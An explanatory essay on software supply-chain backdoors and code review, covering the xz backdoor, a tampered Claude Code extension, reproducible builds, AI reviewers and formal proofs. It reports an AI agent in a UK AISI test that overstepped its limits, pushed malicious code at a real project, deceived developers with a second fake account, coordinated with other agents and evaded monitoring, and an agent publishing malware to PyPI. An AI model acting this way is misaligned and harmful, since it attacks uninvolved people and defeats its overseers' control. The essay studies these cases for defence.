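Andres Freund found the xz Utils backdoor by accident. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, a post to the public mailing list oss-security, Freund (2024) reported that he had noticed odd symptoms over several weeks on a development version of Debian, a widely used Linux system. SSH logins were using a lot of processor time, and a tool that checks how programs use memory was reporting errors. When he timed a login under a username that didn't exist, the server took 0.8 seconds to refuse it with the new liblzma installed and 0.3 seconds without it.

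Finding the cause took some persistence. OpenSSH, the program that handles these logins, doesn't use liblzma directly. Debian and several other distributors modify OpenSSH to work with another part of the system, which depends on liblzma. Someone who knew only OpenSSH's source code would have had no reason to suspect a compression library. The slowdown also disappeared when Freund started the server by hand, which he attributed to the attacker's precautions against being studied. He then recorded the sequence of instructions the program ran with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for where the two recordings diverged.

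Freund first blamed Debian's packaging, but the problem turned out to be in the xz project's own releases. One of the project's maintainers seemed to be involved, so he reported it to Debian's security team and a mailing list for distributors instead. He published his findings on 29 March, about five weeks after the first bad release. Few distributors had adopted either version by then, and those that had were mostly using them in pre-release systems.

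The backdoor had already caused memory errors, which led to changes in version 5.6.1. The person who made those changes discussed them on several mailing lists as "fixes", so the attacker was apparently able to give an innocent explanation for a symptom of the backdoor. Freund saw these conversations as evidence that the account's owner was responsible, since someone who had merely hijacked the account would have found them hard to keep up.

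### What kind of understanding caught the backdoor

Freund wrote that he was neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer (someone who works out what a program does without its source code). Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* describes him as a developer of the database system PostgreSQL. He had no part in running the xz project, so he can't have had its theory in Naur's sense. He knew roughly how long a login should take and how to find out why one took longer. Someone can have this kind of mental model of a system's behavior without having read most of the code.

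Freund observed that no test in 5.6.0 used the supposed test files, so a reviewer who asked what they were for would have had good reason to be suspicious. But Jia Tan needed nobody's approval, and a compression project has legitimate reasons to store damaged files that no person can read. Part of the backdoor was also missing from the repository, the public collection of source files that a reviewer would have read. Hackaday noted that looking at the repository revealed nothing amiss.

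One case can't show that odd behaviour usually reveals backdoors. The delay was a flaw in the attacker's work, and Freund might not have noticed a faster version. Successful backdoors with no symptoms are missing from the public record, so the known cases make discovery through odd behaviour look more reliable than it is.

A coding agent could now do much of Freund's tracing, probably faster than he did. Someone would still have to decide that half a second was worth investigating, or set up a system that investigates every such delay. If agents change thousands of lines a week, developers may get used to small unexplained slowdowns. Junior engineers who learn with AI may also be slower to acquire Freund's skill, since Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap in debugging.

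### A tampered copy of a clean program

The attacker in the Claude Code incident was an outsider who broke in, so it wasn't sabotage. But the incident shows how a program can acquire a backdoor even if its developers make no mistake in writing or reviewing it.

Cursor, the maker of the AI coding tool, runs a marketplace where users can install extensions (add-ons) for their code editor. Cursor's *Security notice* of 29 October 2026 reported that the marketplace had offered a modified copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. At most 5,000 users were affected. The modified extension tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to the user's computer and sent back details such as the machine's name and the user's email address. On most machines the attacker couldn't have logged in, because the malicious code contained errors and lacked administrator rights.

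Two weeks later, Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* explained how the attacker had got in. Cursor had shared records of coding-agent sessions with Fireworks, a company that trained and ran AI models for it. The attacker obtained the access key for those records, a few of which contained other credentials that nobody had removed. Those credentials gave access to some of Cursor's internal tools, where the attacker found another credential that let them replace files in the marketplace's cache, a store of copies kept for quick delivery. The attacker put tampered copies of versions 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 there. Open VSX, the public registry that supplies the marketplace, never contained the malicious code.

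Somebody who understood every line of Anthropic's source code would therefore have found nothing wrong, because the malicious code appeared only in the copy that users received. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) found that only one file in the extension differed from the normal version, and a quick look at that file was enough to raise suspicion. The attacker had hardly needed to hide the code, since users don't normally read an extension's files before their editor runs them.

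### How the tampered extension came to light

Cursor's first notice says the company identified the incident that day, but not how. In *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026), the security firm Phorion says it discovered the backdoor. Phorion sells software that watches Macs for suspicious activity, so the extension's behaviour may well have revealed the backdoor, but Hall doesn't say what the first clue was. OpenSourceMalware credits an outside observer, Dean Hardcastle, with alerting it while the attack was under way. None of these accounts describes anyone finding the backdoor by reviewing Anthropic's code.

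The early reports also differed on where the tampered copy came from. OpenSourceMalware wrote that someone had published it on Open VSX and wondered whether an Anthropic employee's account had been compromised. It cautioned that it hadn't established the file's origin, and Cursor's later account contradicts the claim about Open VSX. People could tell within a day that the extension was malicious, but a full public explanation of how it had reached users took two weeks.

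Heaton (2026), in *An 11-hour wait would have stopped the Claude Code extension backdoor*, points out that a company's list of approved extensions would not have helped, because the tampered copy carried the genuine extension's identity. A delay would have. Cursor lets a team's administrator block new versions until they have been public for a chosen number of hours, and a setting above about 12 would have kept out both bad versions. The delay was off by default. (Heaton's consultancy sells advice on such settings.)

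A short wait takes little effort, but it helps only if somebody else finds the problem in that time. A 24-hour delay would not have stopped the xz backdoor, which went undiscovered for about five weeks. Linux distributors' slower release schedules did protect most of their users. Freund encountered the backdoor early because he was running a development version. Delays also hold back urgent security fixes, so a team needs a way to make exceptions.

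### Checking that a program matches its source

Reading the source can't reveal tampering that happens later, so developers need a way to check that the program people download came from that source. The step that turns source files into that program is called the build.

The obvious check is to build the program again and compare the results. This often fails for innocent reasons. If the build tools write the current time into the finished program, for example, two builds of identical source will differ. A reproducible build is one from which such variations have been removed, so that anyone who uses the same source, tools and instructions gets exactly the same file. Debian's developers have worked on this for more than a decade. The check then goes as follows:

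1. The project publishes its source code and the exact versions of the tools that it used.
2. People who don't depend on one another build the program on their own machines.
3. Each of them calculates a checksum, a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint of the file. Changing even one character in the file gives a completely different checksum.
4. They compare their checksums with that of the file offered to users. If theirs agree and the public file's differs, something other than the published source went into the public file.

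Outsiders can do this only if the source is public. For other software, a signed record of origin is more practical. The service that builds a program records which version of the source it used, which instructions it followed and the checksum of the result, and signs the record with a secret key. Others can verify the signature but can't forge it without the key. npm and PyPI, the registries from which developers download JavaScript and Python packages, already let publishers attach such records.

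In the Claude Code case, the attacker could replace files on Cursor's cache, but would have needed Anthropic's signing key or control of its build service to produce a valid record of this kind for the altered file. An editor that required a valid record from Anthropic before installing an extension would have rejected both bad versions without anyone having to understand the code.

These checks work only if someone runs them. Codecov is a company that measures how much of a program its tests cover. Xygeni recounts that in April 2021, a user warned Codecov that a script it distributed did not match its published checksum. Attackers had been altering the script for about two months. Any customer could have checked it, but it's safer to have the installer do so every time.

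### What a match cannot show

The xz backdoor would have been harder to stop this way. Comparing the release files with the repository would have revealed the extra part, which was only in the release files. But release files often contain material that developers generate when preparing a release, so a difference was not suspicious in itself. A distributor that treated the release files as the source could have rebuilt the library perfectly and got the same backdoor each time. If Jia Tan had put all the malicious code in the repository, comparing the two would have found no mismatch.

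Signatures had the same weakness, because a valid signature shows only that the holder of a key approved a file, even if that holder is dishonest. Replying to Freund's message, Anthony Liguori (2024) warned against trusting even older xz releases from the project's website, since the attacker clearly had the signing key and could easily have altered them.

Records of origin are still useful after someone discovers a backdoor. If the records identify the author and build behind every release, the team can find everything else the same person or agent worked on. But someone has to examine those other changes to decide whether they are safe.

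Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a deeper problem in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Suppose an attacker alters a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. Anyone who reads the compiler's source can see the alteration. But developers normally use an existing compiler to build the next version of the same compiler, so the attacker can add a second alteration that makes the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiles a clean copy of its own source. After building this compiler, the attacker deletes both alterations from the source. From then on, the source of both the compiler and the login program is clean, but every compiled login program still contains the backdoor.

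Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Reproducible builds alone don't solve this problem, because people who use the same altered compiler will get the same altered program, with matching checksums.

David A. Wheeler developed a partial answer in the 2000s. His method uses a second compiler of unrelated origin to compile the suspect compiler's clean source code, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again. The final file should be identical to the suspect compiler if that compiler hasn't been tampered with and its build is reproducible. A hidden alteration should make the two differ, unless the second compiler has been altered in a matching way. The method requires at least one tool that the attacker hasn't reached, but it doesn't require people to create everything themselves, as Thompson's conclusion suggests they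 must.

A coding agent is now in a similar position to Thompson's compiler, because developers rely on what it produces from their instructions. An attacker who altered the agent could affect the programs that users asked it to write. The attacker in October had apparently not altered the agent itself, since OpenSourceMalware found that the main program file bundled with the extension was the official one. Unlike a compiler, an agent writes source code that people can read, so they have a chance to notice the harm before the build. A team that merges the code unread gives up that chance, and a signed record of origin will still correctly show that the finished program matches the unread source.

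## The AI agent that tried to get malicious code into an open-source project

In July 2026, an AI agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. The attempt resembled the xz attack, but it took days instead of years, and no one had told the agent to do it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing the agent's hacking skills, but the project had nothing to do with the test. A student who read the change warned the project, and the maintainer rejected it.

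### From a test network to a stranger's project

UK AISI had asked the agent to break into a simulated company network and retrieve a protected piece of data. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agent's attempts within the rules failed. The agent then noticed that a machine in the network contacted GitHub, and looked there for a project whose software the machine might be downloading. It chose one whose developers had no link to the test. The agent planned to get malicious code into the project and wait for the machine to download it, according to *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (Deutscher, 2026).

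The agent opened a GitHub account and submitted a pull request. Gooding reports in *UK Cyber Test* that the harmful code came with a legitimate bug fix, so a reviewer who checked only whether the change fixed the bug would probably have been satisfied.

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, read the change and warned publicly that it was malicious. The agent altered the code, said the suspicious part was left over from private testing, and kept pressing the maintainer to merge the change. It then used a second account to pose as a user of the project who had reviewed the change and found it helpful.

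Demir didn't know he was arguing with an AI, and its replies made him doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and found he had been right. The maintainer closed the pull request for security reasons.

The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the effort lasted 34 hours and ended only when the agent reached its limit on how much text it could process. The agent was still arguing for the change at that point. During the effort, it also sent deceptive messages to developers and tried to get other people's AI coding tools to run malicious code.

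UK AISI found out on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Its staff stopped every run within an hour. However, UK AISI's *Incident Report* dates the first unsanctioned actions to 25 July and acknowledges that nobody had set up monitoring of the agents while they worked.

### Ten runs out of 122

UK AISI ran two versions of the exercise a total of 122 times with seven models. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) places in nine of the model's 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs.

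Nine in 43 is about 21%, but the nine runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub in which it offered to work with other agents on the same exercise and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used them. Most of the 19 actions also belonged to a single line of activity by one agent. The 21% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often Mythos 5 would start such an attack by itself.

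The conditions were unusual too. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, which are filters that block dangerous activity. It did this to measure what the models could do at their most capable, and it stresses that the public can't get the models in this form. (Mythos 5 isn't on general sale at all. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* says that Anthropic offers it by invitation for defensive security work, without the filters built into its public sibling, Fable 5.)

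In some runs, the instructions also mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, which made the exercise very hard or impossible to solve honestly. This mistake can't fully explain the rule-breaking, because agents also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, because UK AISI had not thought that models with alignment training needed to be told.

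UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm. By October it had restricted internet access, added real-time monitoring of runs, and changed how it designs its tests, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Why the model went ahead

The most natural excuse for the model is that it mistook the maintainer for part of the simulation. It was working in a simulated network, and in its notes it called the people it targeted "personas". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by UK AISI, tested this excuse by replaying the incident with a simulated internet, so that nothing could reach a real person.

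An agent on a long task regularly condenses its earlier work into a summary and carries on from there. This gave the researchers a convenient place to change what the model knew:

1. They took the summary from just before the agent submitted its code, and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test.
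3. They let the model continue the task from the edited summary, and recorded whether it went on attacking or preparing to attack.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether the rules allowed it.

With about four additions, the model answered more often than not that the attack would do harm and was out of bounds. But its behaviour stayed the same, and even with all 16 additions it continued the attack in all 25 replays. It usually stopped only when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, and even then it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

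The excuse therefore fails, at least for the replays, because the model attacked in situations where it would have given the right answer if asked. An explicit prohibition also worked far better than facts from which any decent person would have inferred it. That's a reason for companies to write down what their agents must not do, although the model still disobeyed 3 times in 25, which is too often for an order not to attack someone.

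Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the model directly whether the maintainer was real, and listed 15 kinds of invalid reason it gave for thinking otherwise. The most common, found in 90% of answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Others were that the maintainer's profile mentioned AI tools, and that the maintainer opened pull requests and merged them within about a minute. Plenty of real developers now work like this, so the model was in effect treating a person who used AI agents as if that person were an AI agent.

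All the invalid reasons supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's conclusions depended partly on which ones would let it finish the task. They suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks even when their reasoning was bad, but they didn't have enough information about Anthropic's training to check.

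Anthropic, which called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", has a slightly different hypothesis. Deutscher reports that its researchers suspect a kind of momentum, in which the model takes its notes and earlier actions as signs that someone has already approved its course. The two explanations are compatible, and the replays don't separate them. The model attacked even without the misleading words in its notes, so those words weren't the sole cause. But the edited summaries still described the steps it had already taken towards the attack, so momentum could still have been a cause. Both explanations also rest partly on the model's written reasoning, which may not be what drove its behaviour.

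In the replays with all 16 additions, the researchers repeated their question after every step. As the task went on, the model said more often that the maintainer was simulated, though the evidence didn't support this. Teams that rely on an agent's account of its own work may therefore find it least reliable at the end of a long task, which is when the agent usually writes the description of its pull request.

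### Whether other models do the same

Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether the incident was a fluke by putting eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, several times each. Every exercise had a permitted target, and they counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone else.

| Model | Developer | Simulated runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
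| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5, but Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real. The later models suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, and a model may behave well because it suspects a test. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also uncertain. In 89% of its runs, that model stated that the results it was getting were made up, so it might act differently on the real internet. Opus 4.8 often ran out of room to work before the exercise was over, so its 8% may be too low.

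The zero for GPT-5.5 is also less reassuring than it looks, because in its written reasoning the model mostly cited practical obstacles, as Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did. In one run, for example, Mythos 5 gave up because it couldn't get an email address or a GitHub account. When Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 held back, the main reason it gave was that the attack was harmful or outside the task.

### Packages that nobody had to approve

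The attack on the GitHub project needed a maintainer's consent, but some other attacks on the software supply chain don't. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in an earlier test, Mythos 5 built a malicious Python package and published it on PyPI, the public registry. Anyone can publish a new package there without a reviewer's approval.

The evaluators had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. This makes its behaviour more excusable than in the UK AISI case, where the internet access was intentional. As in that case, its safeguards were off, and Anthropic said they would have blocked the behaviour.

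Anthropic found the package only by searching old records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 test transcripts, which turned up this incident and two others in which Claude models got into real systems. The scan missed some transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

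Anthropic also had an automated monitor that reads transcripts afterwards, but according to Järviniemi and colleagues, it would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did. The monitor would have read the model's reasoning, which made the attack sound legitimate. A human reviewer who relies on an agent's explanation of a change could be misled in the same way, even if the agent isn't trying to hide anything.

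OpenAI's agents have caused similar trouble. On 11 September 2026, the company published a notice about an incident involving RubyGems, the equivalent registry for the Ruby programming language. Järviniemi and colleagues cite this incident and others involving models from Meta and Google as evidence that attacks on real targets are not limited to one developer's models.

### Why human reading worked this time

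The July incident is the strongest evidence so far that people can catch sabotage by reading code, since a person recognised that an AI agent's code was malicious before anyone merged it. Neither automated tests nor the agent's operators stopped the code. But almost everything about the incident made the reader's job easier.

Anyone checking the code had one small change to read, and it came from a stranger. The harmful part would have installed malware, which a reader can recognise as dangerous from a few lines, like the flaws that reviewers on Chromium OS usually caught. The project was also open to the public, which is how someone with no role in it came to read the change.

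Even so, the attempt came close to succeeding. Demir was starting to doubt his correct judgement because two accounts disagreed with him, and he settled the question by running the code, which most reviewers wouldn't bother to do. UK AISI credits the maintainer with catching the code, but SC Media reports that Demir gave the warning, and nobody can know whether the maintainer would have refused the change without it. UK AISI concludes that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on "human vigilance", not on a technical barrier that would hold against a more capable agent.

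If Mythos 5 described the project correctly, the maintainer merged their own pull requests about a minute after opening them, which Järviniemi and colleagues consider typical of someone who works with AI agents. The maintainer may have read the code carefully before opening the pull requests. But if they didn't, and a trusted agent wrote it, a backdoor in that code would have met much less resistance than the stranger's did.

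### A company's own coding agent

The July attack wasn't sabotage by the usual definition, because nobody on the project had trusted the agent with anything. A company's own coding agent is trusted from the start. It has an account and permission to propose changes, its colleagues expect its work to be useful, and it can submit more code in a week than anyone will read closely. If the code is private, a student from outside the company can't read it either.

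Researchers have tested one part of this: whether models misbehave in such a position. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested four models as coding assistants in a simulated AI company and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. In a later round, UK AISI found that Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model, continued sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6 and was much more likely to produce output that didn't match its reasoning. UK AISI cautioned that models may have behaved differently because they recognised the test, and that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

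These tests examine what the agent does but don't show whether its colleagues would notice, and the evidence on that is indirect. Chen and Stratton didn't measure how much harmful code gets through review. Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers about AI-written changes in general, not about an agent they work with every day. None of these researchers mixed harmful changes into a busy company's agent-written code to see how many its staff would catch.

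The July incident may also make agents look more dangerous than they are in ordinary work. The model was doing a hacking exercise, sometimes an impossible one, with its safeguards off, and Järviniemi and colleagues make no claim about other kinds of task. An agent asked to tidy up a payroll program has little reason to attack anyone. But if it came to treat a harmful step as the way to finish its work, it would not face the obstacles that most often stopped Mythos 5 in the simulations, because the company would already have given it an account.

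## AI reviewers and mathematical proofs as substitutes for human reading

A company that can't read everything its coding agent writes could have another AI system read it, or ask the agent for a mathematical proof that the code does what it should. If either check worked well enough, it would matter much less whether anyone at the company understood the code. Kleppmann (2025) makes this case for proofs in *Prediction*, and would prefer AI-generated code with a proof to handwritten code. A more ambitious idea is the "lights-off" software factory, in which AI both writes and reviews the code, like a car plant so automated that nobody needs the lights on.

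### How old bugs became a test for AI reviewers

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested how close AI reviewers are to making this possible. Many earlier benchmarks scored an AI reviewer by how well its comments matched those of human reviewers, so it lost points for noticing something they had missed. Yang and colleagues instead used old pull requests that contained a bug people had since confirmed and fixed. They collected the bugs in two ways:

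- **Before the merge:** a human reviewer had pointed out the bug in a comment, and the author had then fixed it.
- **After the merge:** someone had reported the bug, and a later pull request had fixed it. The researchers looked up which earlier pull request had last changed the lines that the fix replaced. An AI model then weeded out cases in which that earlier change had not caused the bug.

This gave the researchers 1,000 tasks from 98 popular open-source projects, split evenly between the two types, and another 800 from two very large private codebases at one company. They checked 40 of the bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real defects that a reviewer could have found.

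Each review agent got a copy of the project as it stood at the time, along with the change, its title and its description. The researchers deleted all later history, restricted internet access, and didn't tell the agent that there was a bug. The agent could search the project and run code before listing the problems it found, most severe first. Three AI models then voted on whether any of the top five findings described the known bug. The researchers scored 40 reviews themselves and almost always agreed with the models' verdicts.

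### What the review agents caught and missed

The best agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, caught 71.9% of the bugs in the open-source projects. Each review took about ten minutes and cost about three dollars. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had caught 47.7%. Stronger models have appeared since, so today's figure is probably higher.

Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had noticed before the merge and 64.2% of the bugs they had missed. The second result is more impressive because it shows that an AI reviewer can find most of the known bugs that a project's own reviewers let through.

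The paper's comparison with people is less informative. The paper states that humans alone catch 50% of the bugs, and that humans and the best agent together would catch 82.1%. But the first figure is 50% because the researchers took half of the bugs from human review comments, and the 82.1% is the average of 100% and 64.2%. The benchmark also can't include bugs that nobody has found, such as a successful backdoor.

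The agents did worse on large changes and on changes that mixed several kinds of files, such as source code, tests and settings. After adjusting for size and other differences, the researchers found that an agent's odds of catching a new bug were about half as high when the pull request was itself a bug fix as when it added a feature. They suspect that the agents were busy checking whether the fix worked. This weakness is worrying because the agent in the July incident sent its malicious code along with a legitimate bug fix.

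The agents' odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when a reader could see it in the changed lines alone as when finding it required knowledge of the rest of the program or a test run. Only 23% of the bugs in the private codebases were visible this way, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, and the agents' performance was up to 25.5% lower on the private code. This difference in visibility explained about a fifth of the drop. The models may also have seen some of the open-source fixes during training, which can't have happened with the private code.

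Across the six strongest models, the agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but correctly described the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their steps reading and searching, and only 8% running code.

Some agents trusted what the author had written. In one task from Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, every model approved code that didn't do what a comment and the pull request's description said it should. In another task, Opus 5 treated the faulty line as an example of correct code and concentrated on checking other parts of the file. The bugs in both tasks were honest mistakes, whereas a saboteur would write a misleading description on purpose.

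Yang and colleagues conclude that a software factory can run without human review only for narrow, low-stakes changes. They want an accountable person to make the final decision on anything more consequential, though they expect the boundary to move as models improve. AI reviewers have also done well against deliberate harm. In an experiment in *CyberDual*, by a different team (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), they caught 85 to 91% of working attacks.

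### Developers who start from an AI's review

Leaving the decision to a person adds little protection if that person looks only where the AI has looked. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, which the lights-off researchers cite as a warning, describes a controlled experiment on this. Its 29 participants had an average of 11 years' programming experience and did 72 reviews of small programs containing planted flaws. Most of the flaws made the code harder to maintain, and the rest made it work incorrectly.

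The participants did a third of the reviews entirely by hand and started another third from a review by GPT-4. They started the remaining third from a review that named every planted flaw. The researchers had written that review but presented it as AI-generated.

Participants who started from GPT-4's review reported more problems than those working by hand, an average of 11.8 compared with 7.7, but the increase was in minor ones. Both groups found a median of 50% of the planted flaws, which independent developers had rated as more serious than the other problems. GPT-4's reviews had already named 42% of those flaws, so the participants who started from them added few of their own. They kept most of what GPT-4 had reported and tended to comment on the same lines. Together they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for the participants working by hand.

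Even the review that named every planted flaw saved no time, because people still had to check each comment against the code.

GPT-4 is far weaker than the review agents of 2026, and a better reviewer would have named more of the serious flaws, but the effect on attention may well persist. A person who read mainly the lines the AI had flagged would be less likely to find a backdoor the AI had missed. The paper suggests showing people the AI's review only after they have written their own, which would take almost no extra effort. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) also recommends that people keep control of the key decisions, but it lists automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system reports, among the unsolved problems.

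### Why most alarms would be false

Sabotage is rare, which makes even an accurate detector hard to use. Suppose a company merges 100,000 changes a year and ten of them contain sabotage. An AI reviewer flags 90% of the sabotaged changes and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotaged changes | 9 | 1 | 10 |
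| Harmless changes | 1,000 | 98,990 | 99,990 |
| All changes | 1,009 | 98,991 | 100,000 |

The reviewer correctly passes 99% of the harmless changes, but only 9 of its 1,009 alarms are for sabotage, because harmless changes far outnumber sabotaged ones. If its error rate on harmless changes fell to 0.1%, it would still raise about 100 false alarms along with the 9 real ones.

Ordinary vulnerabilities are much more common than sabotage, so a far larger share of alarms about them can be real. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. Outside security firms checked 1,900 of them and confirmed 90.8%. By late May 2026, nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119. Anthropic attributed this to a shortage of reviewers.

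In the invented example, one person spending an hour on each alarm would need about six months to check them all. A company that merges 100,000 changes a year could afford that. It's harder to make sure that the person still judges alarms correctly after dismissing more than a hundred false ones for every real one. If they wrongly dismissed half of the real alarms, the company would stop only four or five of the ten sabotaged changes.

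To judge an alarm, someone has to know what the program is supposed to do. Suppose the AI reports that a login page accepts a second password. Anyone, including the AI, can confirm this by running the code. But the second password could be a backdoor or an emergency login that the support team requested, and the code may be the same in both cases. Honest mistakes can raise the same problem. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs break a program's implicit rules and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

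An AI could resolve many alarms by itself if the company had written down its reasons. For example, if nobody recorded a request from the support team, the AI would have to ask someone who remembers it.

### Whether a second AI gives a second opinion

A second, equally accurate AI reviewer could reduce the number of alarms if people investigated only the changes that both reviewers flag. If the two make unrelated mistakes, the invented company gets about 18 alarms a year, 8 of them real. If they make the same mistakes, the company still gets about 1,000 false alarms a year.

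There is some evidence that AI reviewers make the same mistakes as one another. Every model in the Selenium task accepted the same misleading description. In another part of the lights-off experiments, Yang and colleagues had an agent combine three separate reviews of each change. Using a mix of OpenAI and Anthropic models for the reviews gave no better results than using one OpenAI model for all three. However, that OpenAI model also combined the reviews in both cases, and it may have discarded good findings from the other models.

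Working in a team can also make agents check less. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a single agent and a team of nine (a manager and eight programmers) to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and saving money.

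The teams gave up more safety than the single agents did. When all the agents ran on Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for two other models. In a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so a stronger model isn't reliably better or worse in a team.

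Agents in the sepsis teams tended to work only on their own part of the program. The teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program on real data or to fix a harmful result when they noticed one. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though the link was weaker in the news task. Similarly, some developers in Braz and Bacchelli's research said they disregarded security because they assumed someone else had dealt with it.

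Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before the work began. A company that relies on AI reviewers could copy this by making one of them responsible for the whole program.

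None of these agents was trying to cause harm, so the experiments are evidence about neglect, not sabotage. If training has given a model a hidden tendency to do harm, a reviewer that runs on the same model probably has it too, and might deliberately approve the harmful code. This matters in practice because agents are already the only recorded reviewers of many agent-written changes. A model from another company is less likely to share the tendency, but the code author's description of the change can still mislead it.

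### What a computer-checked proof establishes

A proof can be checked without trusting its author. In formal verification, someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do, and proves mathematically that the program meets it. Software called a proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Kleppmann points out that if an AI writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the AI has to try again. Confident descriptions and friendly second accounts, which made Demir doubt his own judgement in July, don't affect the checker's result.

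Tests only sample the possible inputs, but a proof can cover all of them at once, even the passwords that nobody would have time to try. Whether it excludes a backdoor depends on the specification. Compare these two:

1. If someone enters the correct password for an account, the program lets them in.
2. The program lets someone in only if they enter the correct password for the account.

A login page with an extra, secret password meets the first specification, because the ordinary passwords still work. It violates the second, so no valid proof can exist that the page meets it, and the checker would reject any attempt.

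Proofs about real programs used to take experts years, but AI has made them much faster to write. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how the researcher Ilya Sergey used AI coding assistants to complete a 39,000-line proof about part of a programming language in less than a month. Proofs can also find bugs that AI reviewers miss. According to category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, formal verification found several bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed in critical parts of the Monad blockchain.

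### Proofs about 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest example so far, from October 2026, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests programs by fuzzing, which means feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any causes a crash.

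The project already had small test programs that pass data to each library, and these became the specifications. Fuzzing tries as many inputs as time allows. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude instead proved, for 239 of these programs, that no input under 64 MB would cause a crash, a memory error or the failure of a built-in check. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), but nobody has to read them because a computer checks them. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

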